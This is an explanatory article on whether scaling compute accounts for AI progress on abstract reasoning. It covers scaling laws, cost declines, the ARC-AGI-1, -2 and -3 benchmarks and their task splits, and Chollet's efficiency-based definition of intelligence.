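# Does scaling compute explain AI reasoning progress, and what do efficiency benchmarks show?

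## Compute, reasoning models and the ARC-AGI tests

AI researchers disagree about why machines have become so much better at abstract reasoning. In a December 2025 note quoted on Willison's weblog, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, put the cost of a high score on its oldest test at $11.64 per puzzle, down from an estimated $4,500 per puzzle a year earlier. People who credit computing power see this roughly 390-fold drop as proof that scale is enough, while their critics see it as proof that the earlier, expensive systems lacked something that researchers then had to find.

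The news article *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* called the drop a gain in computational efficiency. Both sides could accept that description because it leaves the cause open. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) lean towards the critics in *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's report on that year's competition. They consider the remaining accuracy gap on these puzzles mostly an engineering problem, but describe the efficiency gap as "bottlenecked by fundamental science and new ideas". By December 2026 the harder of the two puzzle tests was effectively saturated, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, so the argument is now mostly about how the systems reached that accuracy and at what cost.

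### Training compute, inference compute and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to set those numbers. Inference compute is the computation the trained model uses to answer a question, including any reasoning it writes out.

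By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Writing a 1,000-token answer would take about 2 × 10^14 operations, so training would use as much compute as writing about 30 billion such answers. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over all users, but they pay for inference every time someone asks a question.

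A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or data. For compute, a usual form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), C is training compute, and E is the error that would remain however much compute developers spent. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to real training runs. The term aC^(−b) is a power law: multiplying C by any fixed factor shrinks this part of the error by a fixed proportion.

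Suppose, for illustration, that E = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.1, with C measured in multiples of a small starting run.

| Compute C | Loss L | Improvement from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.40 | 0.10 |

The first improvement takes nine extra units of compute, while the last takes 9,000 and brings half the benefit. Halving the reducible part of the error takes about a thousand times more compute (2^10, because the exponent b is 0.1). Returns diminish steeply but never reach zero, so both optimists and pessimists about scale can cite the same curve.

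Developers can also shift the curve itself through algorithmic progress, which is an improvement in methods or data that yields the same performance with less compute. Such progress lowers a or E, or raises b. If a new method cut a from 1 to 0.79 in the example, it would match the loss the old method reached with ten times the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of ten. The lower loss alone does not show whether developers used more compute or found a better method.

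Another limit of the formula is that it predicts average error on text, which can fall smoothly without a smooth rise in puzzle-solving. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARC-AGI-2* that developers scaled language models up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles stayed well below human level.

### How a reasoning model differs from an ordinary language model

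An ordinary language model starts its answer straight after the question. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so a hard question with a one-word answer gets little more computation than an easy one. With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps first. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as working memory and computation can grow with the difficulty of the problem.

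Researchers first obtained such chains in 2022 by wording prompts to elicit them. The foundation's launch paper for its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats this as the start of a second way to scale, in which developers increased the computation used to answer a question after years of enlarging training runs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first systems to show the effect of this on ARC-AGI.

These are reasoning models, and their developers trained them to produce long chains instead of relying on the prompt. The usual method is reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the steps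 for the model to copy. Some of the resulting text resembles careful work. In puzzle transcripts that Chollet and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that it needs to "re-examine the box configuration" after a candidate solution fails a constraint.

The method needs a checker and, according to the same report, a model whose original training text covers the domain well enough. The report also gives an example of how much the amount of reasoning can vary. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle, over 1,400 times as many. Extra thinking usually helps up to a point. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, lines connect each model's results at different reasoning levels, and the foundation observes that they typically flatten as thinking time grows.

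### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), an essay that treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles.

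Each puzzle, or task, consists of a few demonstration pairs, typically three, and one or more test inputs. Each pair shows an input grid of coloured cells and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The solver must work out the rule from the demonstrations and build the output grid for each test input, including choosing its dimensions. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is correct.

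The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: the understanding that objects persist and can move or collide and that some things pursue goals, along with basic counting and geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Children typically have this knowledge before age four. Restricting the puzzles to it makes comparisons between people and machines fairer, because having read more gives a solver little advantage.

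ARC Prize's *Official Guide* gives a miniature example in which digits stand for colours, 0 is the background, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The simplest rule that fits all three demonstrations and also works on the test is to find the one coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour, which gives 8 8 / 8 8 for the test. Narrower rules fail. "Fill the grid with colour 1" fits the first demonstration, where a single 1 at the top left produces a grid of 1s, but the second demonstration's output is all 4s. "Fill the grid with the colour of the top-left cell" also fails on the second demonstration, because that cell is blank. "Fill the grid with the colour found in the left-hand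 column" fits all three demonstrations but fails on the test, where that column is empty. Neither the colour 8 nor a coloured cell at the bottom right appears in the demonstrations, so a solver that had only memorised them would have no stored answer to use.

A real puzzle has a larger grid and a less obvious rule. Even so, many ARC-AGI-1 tasks could be solved by brute force, using a program that tries vast numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the demonstrations. Entrants in the first competition, in 2020, mostly used this method, and between them they solved 49% of the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the test might partly reward computing power, and they designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force.

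The newer tasks combine several rules, or apply one rule repeatedly so that each step depends on the last. In one, the solver must stack shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a contextual cue such as the colour of the outline. In another, small rectangles with holes act as a key that shows which colour to give a shape based on its number of holes. People needed 2.7 minutes on average in the foundation's tests, and at least two members of the public solved each task included in the final set.

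### ARC-AGI-3

With ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation moved from static puzzles to turn-based games. The games come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, 2026). A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and picks an action, and the game changes only after an action. The controls vary by game but come from a list of seven: four keys that roughly correspond to directions, a fifth key whose effect varies, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell.

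An AI agent is told which actions are available and how many levels it has passed. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that it is not told what the objects on the screen represent, what its actions do to them, or what completes a level. It has to try an action, compare the grids before and after, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal, and plan towards it. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver all the evidence at the start, whereas here the agent has to gather it and may waste moves doing so.

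The designers left letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they played it.

Scoring depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions an agent needs compared with people. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels carry more weight.

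### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A puzzle measures the ability to handle something new only if the solver has not seen it before. Language models train on much of the public internet, so their training data may include any puzzle with a published solution. Training on test items, or on material similar enough to inflate the score, is called contamination. Because of this risk, ARC Prize divides its tasks by how many people and companies can access them.

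| | Public training | Public evaluation or demonstration | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Anyone may study the public tasks and train on them. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers. The companies must agree to keep none of the data, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time. The private set is not sent to these companies. It is used to test competition entrants' code, which runs without internet access on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, with a budget of about $50 for 120 puzzles. Scores for commercial models and competition entries therefore come from different tasks and very different spending limits.

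Developers can still overfit to a test whose tasks are kept private. Every competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the organisers returned an estimated 10,000 scores, each of which gave entrants a slight hint about what worked on the hidden puzzles. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those without seeing any test items. For this reason, the private games in ARC-AGI-3 use mechanics that overlap little with those in the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the foundation's current testing policy rates the public games as harder than the semi-private set, so a public score is a poor guide to a semi-private one.

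### Meanings of "efficiency"

Much of the dispute is about efficiency, and the word has at least six meanings in this literature:

- Examples: how few demonstrations, or how little earlier practice, a system needs to learn a skill (sample efficiency).
- Operations: how much arithmetic a system performs in training or in answering.
- Tokens: how much text a model writes before it settles on an answer.
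- Dollars: the cost per task, which ARC Prize works out from public retail prices.
- Actions: how many moves a system needs to finish a game level, compared with people.
- Energy: how much electricity the hardware draws to train the model or run it.

A system can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. If a company cuts its prices, the dollar cost falls but the number of operations stays the same. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He cares mainly about sample efficiency, and wants low costs mostly so that he can run more experiments. He says ARC-AGI remains unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding large language models and systems trained on many synthetic puzzles.

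Higher reasoning effort can also lower the total cost of a run. When the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with its standard test software, the run cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and $26,098 at the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the saving to shorter games: the model needed fewer actions, so it made fewer calls and used fewer tokens overall. However, the action count doesn't include thinking, so a model can write a hundred thousand tokens between two key presses and add only one action to its count.

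## The case that more compute and falling costs will close the gap

People who credit compute for AI's progress usually see a high cost per task as a stage that new systems pass through. Their argument has five steps:

1. Throughout the history of AI, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human insight into a problem.
2. The performance of such a method rises predictably with the resources that developers spend on it.
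3. The cost of any fixed level of performance falls several-fold each year.
4. A system that is accurate but expensive today will therefore have a cheap successor of equal accuracy within a few years.
5. A high price shows only that developers reached that accuracy recently. It does not show that the system lacks some ingredient of intelligence.

The steps come from different people, and not all of them accept the conclusion.

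### General methods and built-in knowledge

The argument starts with the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, describes a recurring cycle. Researchers improve a program by building in their own knowledge of a problem. The gains then level off, and a rival program that relies on large amounts of search or learning overtakes it. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of hardware. Researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, but far more becomes available soon after a typical project ends.

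Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching huge numbers of possible moves. Many computer-chess researchers, who had spent their careers encoding human understanding of the game, objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. Critics now make a similar objection to expensive ARC-AGI scores. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

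Sutton also warns researchers against building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". This list is almost the same as the core knowledge that the ARC-AGI puzzles assume. If he is right, a puzzle solver with a hand-coded notion of symmetry will do better at first but later lose to one that learned about symmetry from data.

Sutton's essay supports scaling less strongly than advocates of scaling often think. The winning programs in his examples depended on inventions, such as learning from self-play and, in computer vision, convolutional networks. He recommends looking for methods that can make discoveries, and does not say researchers already have all the methods they need. He has since become a critic of language models.

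### Predictable returns to resources

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the second step in his blog post *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of what developers put into building and operating it. He mainly means data and the computing power spent on training and inference. On this view, intelligence rises by roughly the same amount each time the resources grow tenfold.

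In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in training cost adds 20 percentage points in this example. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink, and the pattern can describe only the middle of a test's range.

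The main historical evidence comes from OpenAI, where Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to language models in 2020. Later that year the company's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, extended the trend. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had suspected from earlier models that the curve was already bending, and that by about 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 went well past that size and stayed on the trend. He used this fitted formula:

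L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would reduce the loss by 28%, to 1.24. The formula cannot hold at every scale because it leaves out the irreducible error E, the loss that remains because text can't be predicted perfectly.

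AI companies still rely on loss to gauge their models. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed it as a common measure for comparing developers' models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now at Anthropic, calls loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, the initial training on text.

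The argument needs a link between better text prediction and better reasoning, which are not obviously the same thing. Gwern supplies one, using rough figures for the error per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. It gets down to about 5 bits by learning which letters are common, to 3 or 4 by learning to spell, and to about 2 by learning which words go together. People manage about 0.7 bits. Much of the remaining gap comes from rare mistakes, such as forgetting that someone in a story died ten sentences ago, and each kind of mistake adds only a tiny amount to the average. To remove them, a model has to keep track of facts and causes.

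A small table of sums is easier to store than a procedure for addition, but the internet contains too many sums for a model to memorise. With enough text, learning the general procedure becomes the more efficient way to predict the answers. Gwern thought GPT-3 had begun to learn such procedures, because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

He also listed ways the theory could fail. Training might need more text than exists, models might keep learning surface facts without ever learning the underlying reasoning, or abstraction might need a different architecture.

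Amodei sees the same returns in the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that scores on mathematics contests rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic had found the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

### How quickly costs fall

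Costs fall partly because better methods shift the scaling curve. Amodei calls the resulting compute-equivalent gain a compute multiplier. He writes that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. Eight multipliers of 1.2 combine to give a gain of about 4.3 times.

Altman and Amodei give different rates of decline, partly because they are measuring different costs.

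| Source of the rate | What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as Altman gives it | Computing hardware | 1.6 times | 10 years |
| Amodei's team, 2020 | Training to a fixed level, through better algorithms | 1.68 times | 9 years |
| Amodei's guess, 2025 | Training to a fixed level, apparently including hardware | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| Altman, 2025 | Using a fixed level of AI | 10 times | 2 years |

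At Amodei's fourfold rate, the cost of the 60% score in his example would fall from $100 million to $10 million in about 20 months. The score $10 million buys would rise from 40% to about 52% in the first year.

The faster rates are estimates by executives whose companies sell AI, and their examples differ widely. Altman cites a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, much steeper than his own rule of a tenfold drop each year. Amodei says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, scored higher on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, which is a somewhat slower decline than Altman's rule. Both examples use list prices, which depend on profit margins as well as efficiency.

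Amodei also argues that the best available model stays expensive even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, because more capable models are so valuable that companies put everything they save into training better ones. Applied to ARC-AGI, his view implies that each test becomes cheap some time after systems first solve it, while the leading scores on the newest test stay expensive. High costs at the frontier are therefore not evidence against the argument, provided that the cost of matching older results keeps falling.

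### Why efficiency comes second

Proponents of scaling expect inefficiency to be temporary because engineers usually get a machine working before they make it efficient. Gwern writes that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before", for several reasons. Once developers have a capable model, they can train a much smaller one to imitate it, sometimes with a hundredth of the parameters or computation. They can also remove parts of the original one at a time to see which ones matter. The original can also be a starting point for related tasks, so developers don't have to repeat the first stage of training.

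Go offers a precedent for closing the gap with more compute. Gwern cites an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of what GPT-3 needed three years later. Its successor, AlphaZero, could play at a professional level without any search, because after the heavy computation of training, the network could choose a good move with little computation. In chess, the final version of Deep Blue reputedly cost more than $5 million in 1997, and Gwern calls the project "otherwise useless". A system can therefore win by brute force, and even come to need little computation to run, without learning to do anything else.

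OpenAI measured the savings directly on OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. The team changed the design many times while training the first version, then trained a second version, called Rerun, from scratch with the finished design. Gwern recounts that Rerun needed only 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the final version of the original. Its developers said they could not have started with Rerun, because they had needed the first run to learn what worked. The fivefold saving fits the engineers' rule of thumb, but it depended on people finding improvements to the design, not on cheaper hardware.

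Sample efficiency is harder for the camp to explain. Amodei admitted to Patel that models train on trillions of tokens, while people never see trillions of words. He suggested that the comparison is unfair because a network starts with random weights, while a human brain starts with evolved structure. On this view, pretraining replaces part of evolution as well as part of childhood learning. He added that a trained model learns well from material in its context, the text it can read at one time. A million tokens of context might take a person days or weeks to read.

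Patel still questioned why companies build separate training exercises to teach models particular office programs if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is to train on enough different tasks for general skill to appear, just as GPT-2 began to generalise when OpenAI moved from narrow collections of text to a broad sample of the internet. He said he did not know the full answer to the sample-efficiency puzzle and guessed that it did not matter. This position is weaker than the one on cost. Cheaper computation makes training on large amounts of data more affordable, but it does not reduce the amount of data models need.

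### Strong and moderate versions

"Scaling" can refer to two claims, the stronger of which is that compute is enough. Gwern defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the view that, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He was once highly sceptical of this but had come round to it by 2020. He attributed the same belief to Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who were then at OpenAI. He also thought that older recurrent networks would probably have worked with enough compute, and that the main benefit of the transformer, the design behind current language models, was efficiency.

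The moderate claim is that compute is the main driver of progress and that the necessary ideas come from routine engineering. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a research page from an institute that tracks AI trends, makes this claim, describing AI progress as "dominated by scale". Altman's formula fits either claim because it doesn't specify who discovers the methods that lower the cost.

Amodei's statements fall between the two. He told Patel that he still holds his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis that clever techniques matter very little. He recalled listing about seven things that do matter: the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two techniques for keeping the calculations numerically stable. In his 2025 essay, he gives ideas a larger role, describing a steady flow of improvements and an occasional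 change in what developers scale. According to a second-hand account in TechDefused, he expects current transformer models to be sufficient with more compute and "occasional small modifications".

According to Gwern, DeepMind in 2020 gave ideas more weight than any of these people did. Its researchers expected to find the right algorithms one by one and combine them, roughly as the brain combines specialised parts, and they valued large computers mainly as tools for that search. Gwern called this view the weak scaling hypothesis.

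The ARC-AGI record fits poorly with the strong claim. Language models had grown for years but still scored below human level on the original puzzles in early 2024, and scores rose sharply only after developers began training models to reason at length. A moderate can accept this and still consider the new training method an ordinary engineering step, in which case the disagreement with the critics is about how ordinary that step was.

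AI systems that do research could make it harder to separate the contributions of compute and ideas. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models sped up the work of AI companies by 15–20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, companies can increasingly use compute to develop new methods. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to gains in compute efficiency. Progress would still depend on compute, but much of it would come through better methods, which contribute only a small part under the strong claim.

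### What would count against the argument

Critics can object that "scaling" has come to cover almost any success. Amodei's list includes data and training objectives, so he can count a success as scaling even when it came from choosing better data or a better objective. In January 2025 he also described reinforcement learning on chains of thought as a new paradigm, but a year later he told Patel that it was "actually just the same" as pretraining. He can answer that his 2017 list already allowed for reinforcement learning. Even so, if scaling can explain every success, its proponents need to specify what would count as a failure.

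Supporters of this case describe some ways it could fail. Altman conditions his forecast on his observations continuing to hold, so it would be weaker if returns stopped following the logarithm of resources or if prices stopped falling quickly. Gwern would be concerned by a curve on which gains stop or begin to need impossible amounts of compute. Amodei described to Patel a world in which models master tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, but never fully extend that skill to work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

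Amodei also expected models to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years of February 2026. He gave what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" about even odds of arriving within one to three years and a 90% chance within ten. None of those periods had ended by December 2026.

Checking these forecasts will show how far AI has got, but little about why. If a radically new method produced the geniuses on schedule, Amodei's dates would be right even though the strong claim was wrong. A sceptic's post written after GPT-3 appeared, *larger language models may disappoint you*, made a more relevant prediction. It predicted that bigger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that this reasoning would achieve little. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-2 scores of 2026 contradict that forecast if reasoning models are just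 larger language models. If their training was a new idea, the sceptic may have been right about the models he had in mind. To test the strong claim directly, researchers would have to increase only the compute, keeping the architecture and training method fixed, and see whether the scores still rose.

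## The case that efficient reasoning needs new ideas

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how the system acquired it. On this view, a rise in puzzle scores from added compute alone would not settle whether the system had become more intelligent. Other critics of scaling agree with him that current systems lack something, but disagree about what it is.

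### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it gains new skills. The two usually go together in people, because a person who becomes strong at chess must have learned it using general abilities that would also help with many other tasks. A machine can play equally well using methods that are useful only for chess.

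Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything truly new. He considers OpenAI Five a milder case. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at Dota 2, but it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

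### Chollet's formula

The full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For one task and one course of training, it comes down to

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities as shares of the shortest computer program that solves the task:

- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches, weighted by how much we value the task.
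- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that works perfectly in training. It is zero if that program already passes the test.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, added up step by step.

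If a fast learner has learned everything useful after ten steps of training, another 90 steps add nothing to its experience, whereas all 100 steps count toward the experience of a slow learner that needs them.

For example, two systems might learn a game and then win 90% of the test levels. Each starts with 20% of the solution. The practice levels supply another 30%, and the systems must work out the remaining 50%. System A absorbs each piece of information the first time, while System B has to see it six times, so System B's experience is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8.

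| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 90% | 90% |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 1.0 | 0.25 |

By Chollet's measure, System A is four times as intelligent at this task, even though the two systems would tie on a leaderboard. A third system with the whole solution built in would score zero on his measure however well it played, because it would have a generalization difficulty of zero.

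Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet also considers it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, at the same level of skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, criticizes him for proving no theorems with this formalism. It questions whether intelligence as a whole reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and says that others may be equally valid.

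### Computation, energy and cost per task

The formula's denominator contains no dollars, operations or units of energy. If System A cost $1,000 per level to run and System B cost ten cents, A would still come out four times as intelligent. Chollet left these out on purpose because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful thing for researchers to work on at the time. He names other kinds of efficiency that they could add to the formula, for instance as a penalty. These concern the computation needed to create or use a skill, time, energy, and the risks a system runs while learning. He adds that efficient use of information often goes with low energy use and low risk, but does not say the same of computation.

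Cost per task is therefore a poor proxy for the quantity he defined. Training a model on ten million synthetic puzzles may help it spot each rule sooner, write less and cost less to run. But the training also adds to its priors, so the formula gives it a lower value for the same score. A system that knew little at the start and worked out every rule by long search might cost far more and still get a higher value. Critics who treat spending $4,500 on a puzzle as a sign of low intelligence must also assume that a system with a real grasp of the rule would not have to search so much.

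The formula also gives limited support to the objection that models train on trillions of words, because it counts only information relevant to the task. When a model solves a grid puzzle, the formula barely penalizes it for having read every recipe on the internet. The amount of puzzle-like material in the training data matters much more than the total amount of text.

Counting actions in a game comes closer to Chollet's idea than measuring cost does. ARC Prize describes cost as a measure of computational resources and the number of actions as a measure of how much experience of a game a player needed. But the action count starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training.

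### Elegance as a short description

Critics often say that expensive solutions lack elegance. The idea has a precise version in the principle of minimum description length, which recommends choosing the program that minimises

length of the program + length of the corrections needed to reproduce the examples

The miniature puzzle from ARC Prize's guide shows why this might help. Each of its three demonstrations fills a two-by-two grid with the colour of the grid's one coloured cell. The three outputs contain 12 cells, each with ten possible values, so a program that stored them would need about 40 bits. Suppose that "find the coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour" takes 20 bits in some programming language. Only about two million programs are that short or shorter, while there are a trillion ways to fill 12 cells. If the outputs had no pattern, the chance that any of those programs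 would reproduce them would be about one in 500,000. A short program that fits therefore probably captures the real rule and will probably work on the test grid too, where the stored outputs would be no help.

The advantage grows with the size of the examples. Storing three outputs of 30 by 30 cells would take about 9,000 bits, but the rule would still take 20.

The result depends on the programming language. Twenty bits are enough only if the language already has short commands for finding and filling, which is one reason Chollet wanted developers to build core knowledge into general AI systems. Shorter programs are more likely to generalize, but he warned in 2019 that the shortest program that fits the examples may still fail on new cases. Suppose a point at −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and one at 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both. If a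 new point at −0.1 turns out to be true, that rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. In Chollet's view, preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression", so it can require a longer program. His term for generalization difficulty measures what the shortest program that fits the training examples misses.

Even so, his current work relies heavily on compression. According to Summify's summary of a March 2026 interview, his company Ndea is trying to replace neural networks with the most concise symbolic models that explain the data, and expects them to need far less training data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) applies a similar principle to ARC-AGI with a small program that contains no neural network, though one of its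 headings is "Compression Is Not All You Need".

Supporters of scaling can accept most of this. Gwern also relies on compression in arguing that a network will learn addition because the procedure takes less room than a table of sums. The two sides disagree about whether training a large network to predict text will find the short program or mostly accumulate many partial ones.

### Why search might not extend to unfamiliar problems

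People who think efficient reasoning needs new ideas think that search alone fails on unfamiliar problems because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length. With 100 basic grid operations, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible programs of ten steps. A thousand times more compute would let a blind search handle programs only one and a half steps longer.

Compression shrinks the search. If a solver has already saved two useful five-step routines as single operations, it can write the same ten-step program in two steps and has only about 10,000 combinations to try. In Chollet's plan, as The Decoder describes it, a neural network would extract reusable pieces like these into a growing library and suggest which to try, and a symbolic search would assemble them. A system without such a library can still do well on familiar problems if it has learned from training where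 to look. On a truly new problem, that training may not help, and the system would then have to do the full search.

Chollet thought that OpenAI's o3 was already a search of this kind, guided by a language model. In a passage quoted by Willison, Chollet attributes o3's use of tens of millions of tokens per puzzle to the "enormous number of paths" it had to explore, including dead ends. In remarks reproduced in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he also pointed out that o3's candidate programs were instructions in ordinary language. A computer can run code and compare its output with the demonstrations, but o3 had to rely on a model to judge whether its instructions worked.

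The o3 result also gives some support to the other side, because even a large search can depend on a model that generalizes better than its predecessors. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noted that the most expensive run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words. The system had to choose an answer without being told which attempts were right, so the correct answer had to stand out among them. GPT-3 would probably not have managed this with any number of attempts.

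### ARC Prize's judgement after the 2025 contest

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize applied this reasoning to its own puzzles and judged that the accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem, but that the efficiency gap needed new ideas. One result from that autumn shows why it separated the two. The company Poetiq wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in software that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

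The judgement rests on the claim by ARC Prize (2025) that how well reasoning models reason depends on what they know. ARC Prize argued that AI could already automate any kind of task that its training data covered well and that a program could check, with "no new science needed", but expected reasoning models to struggle with other tasks. It found this dependence on knowledge strange, since "human reasoning capability is not bound to knowledge", and listed a way to separate knowledge from reasoning among the ideas still missing.

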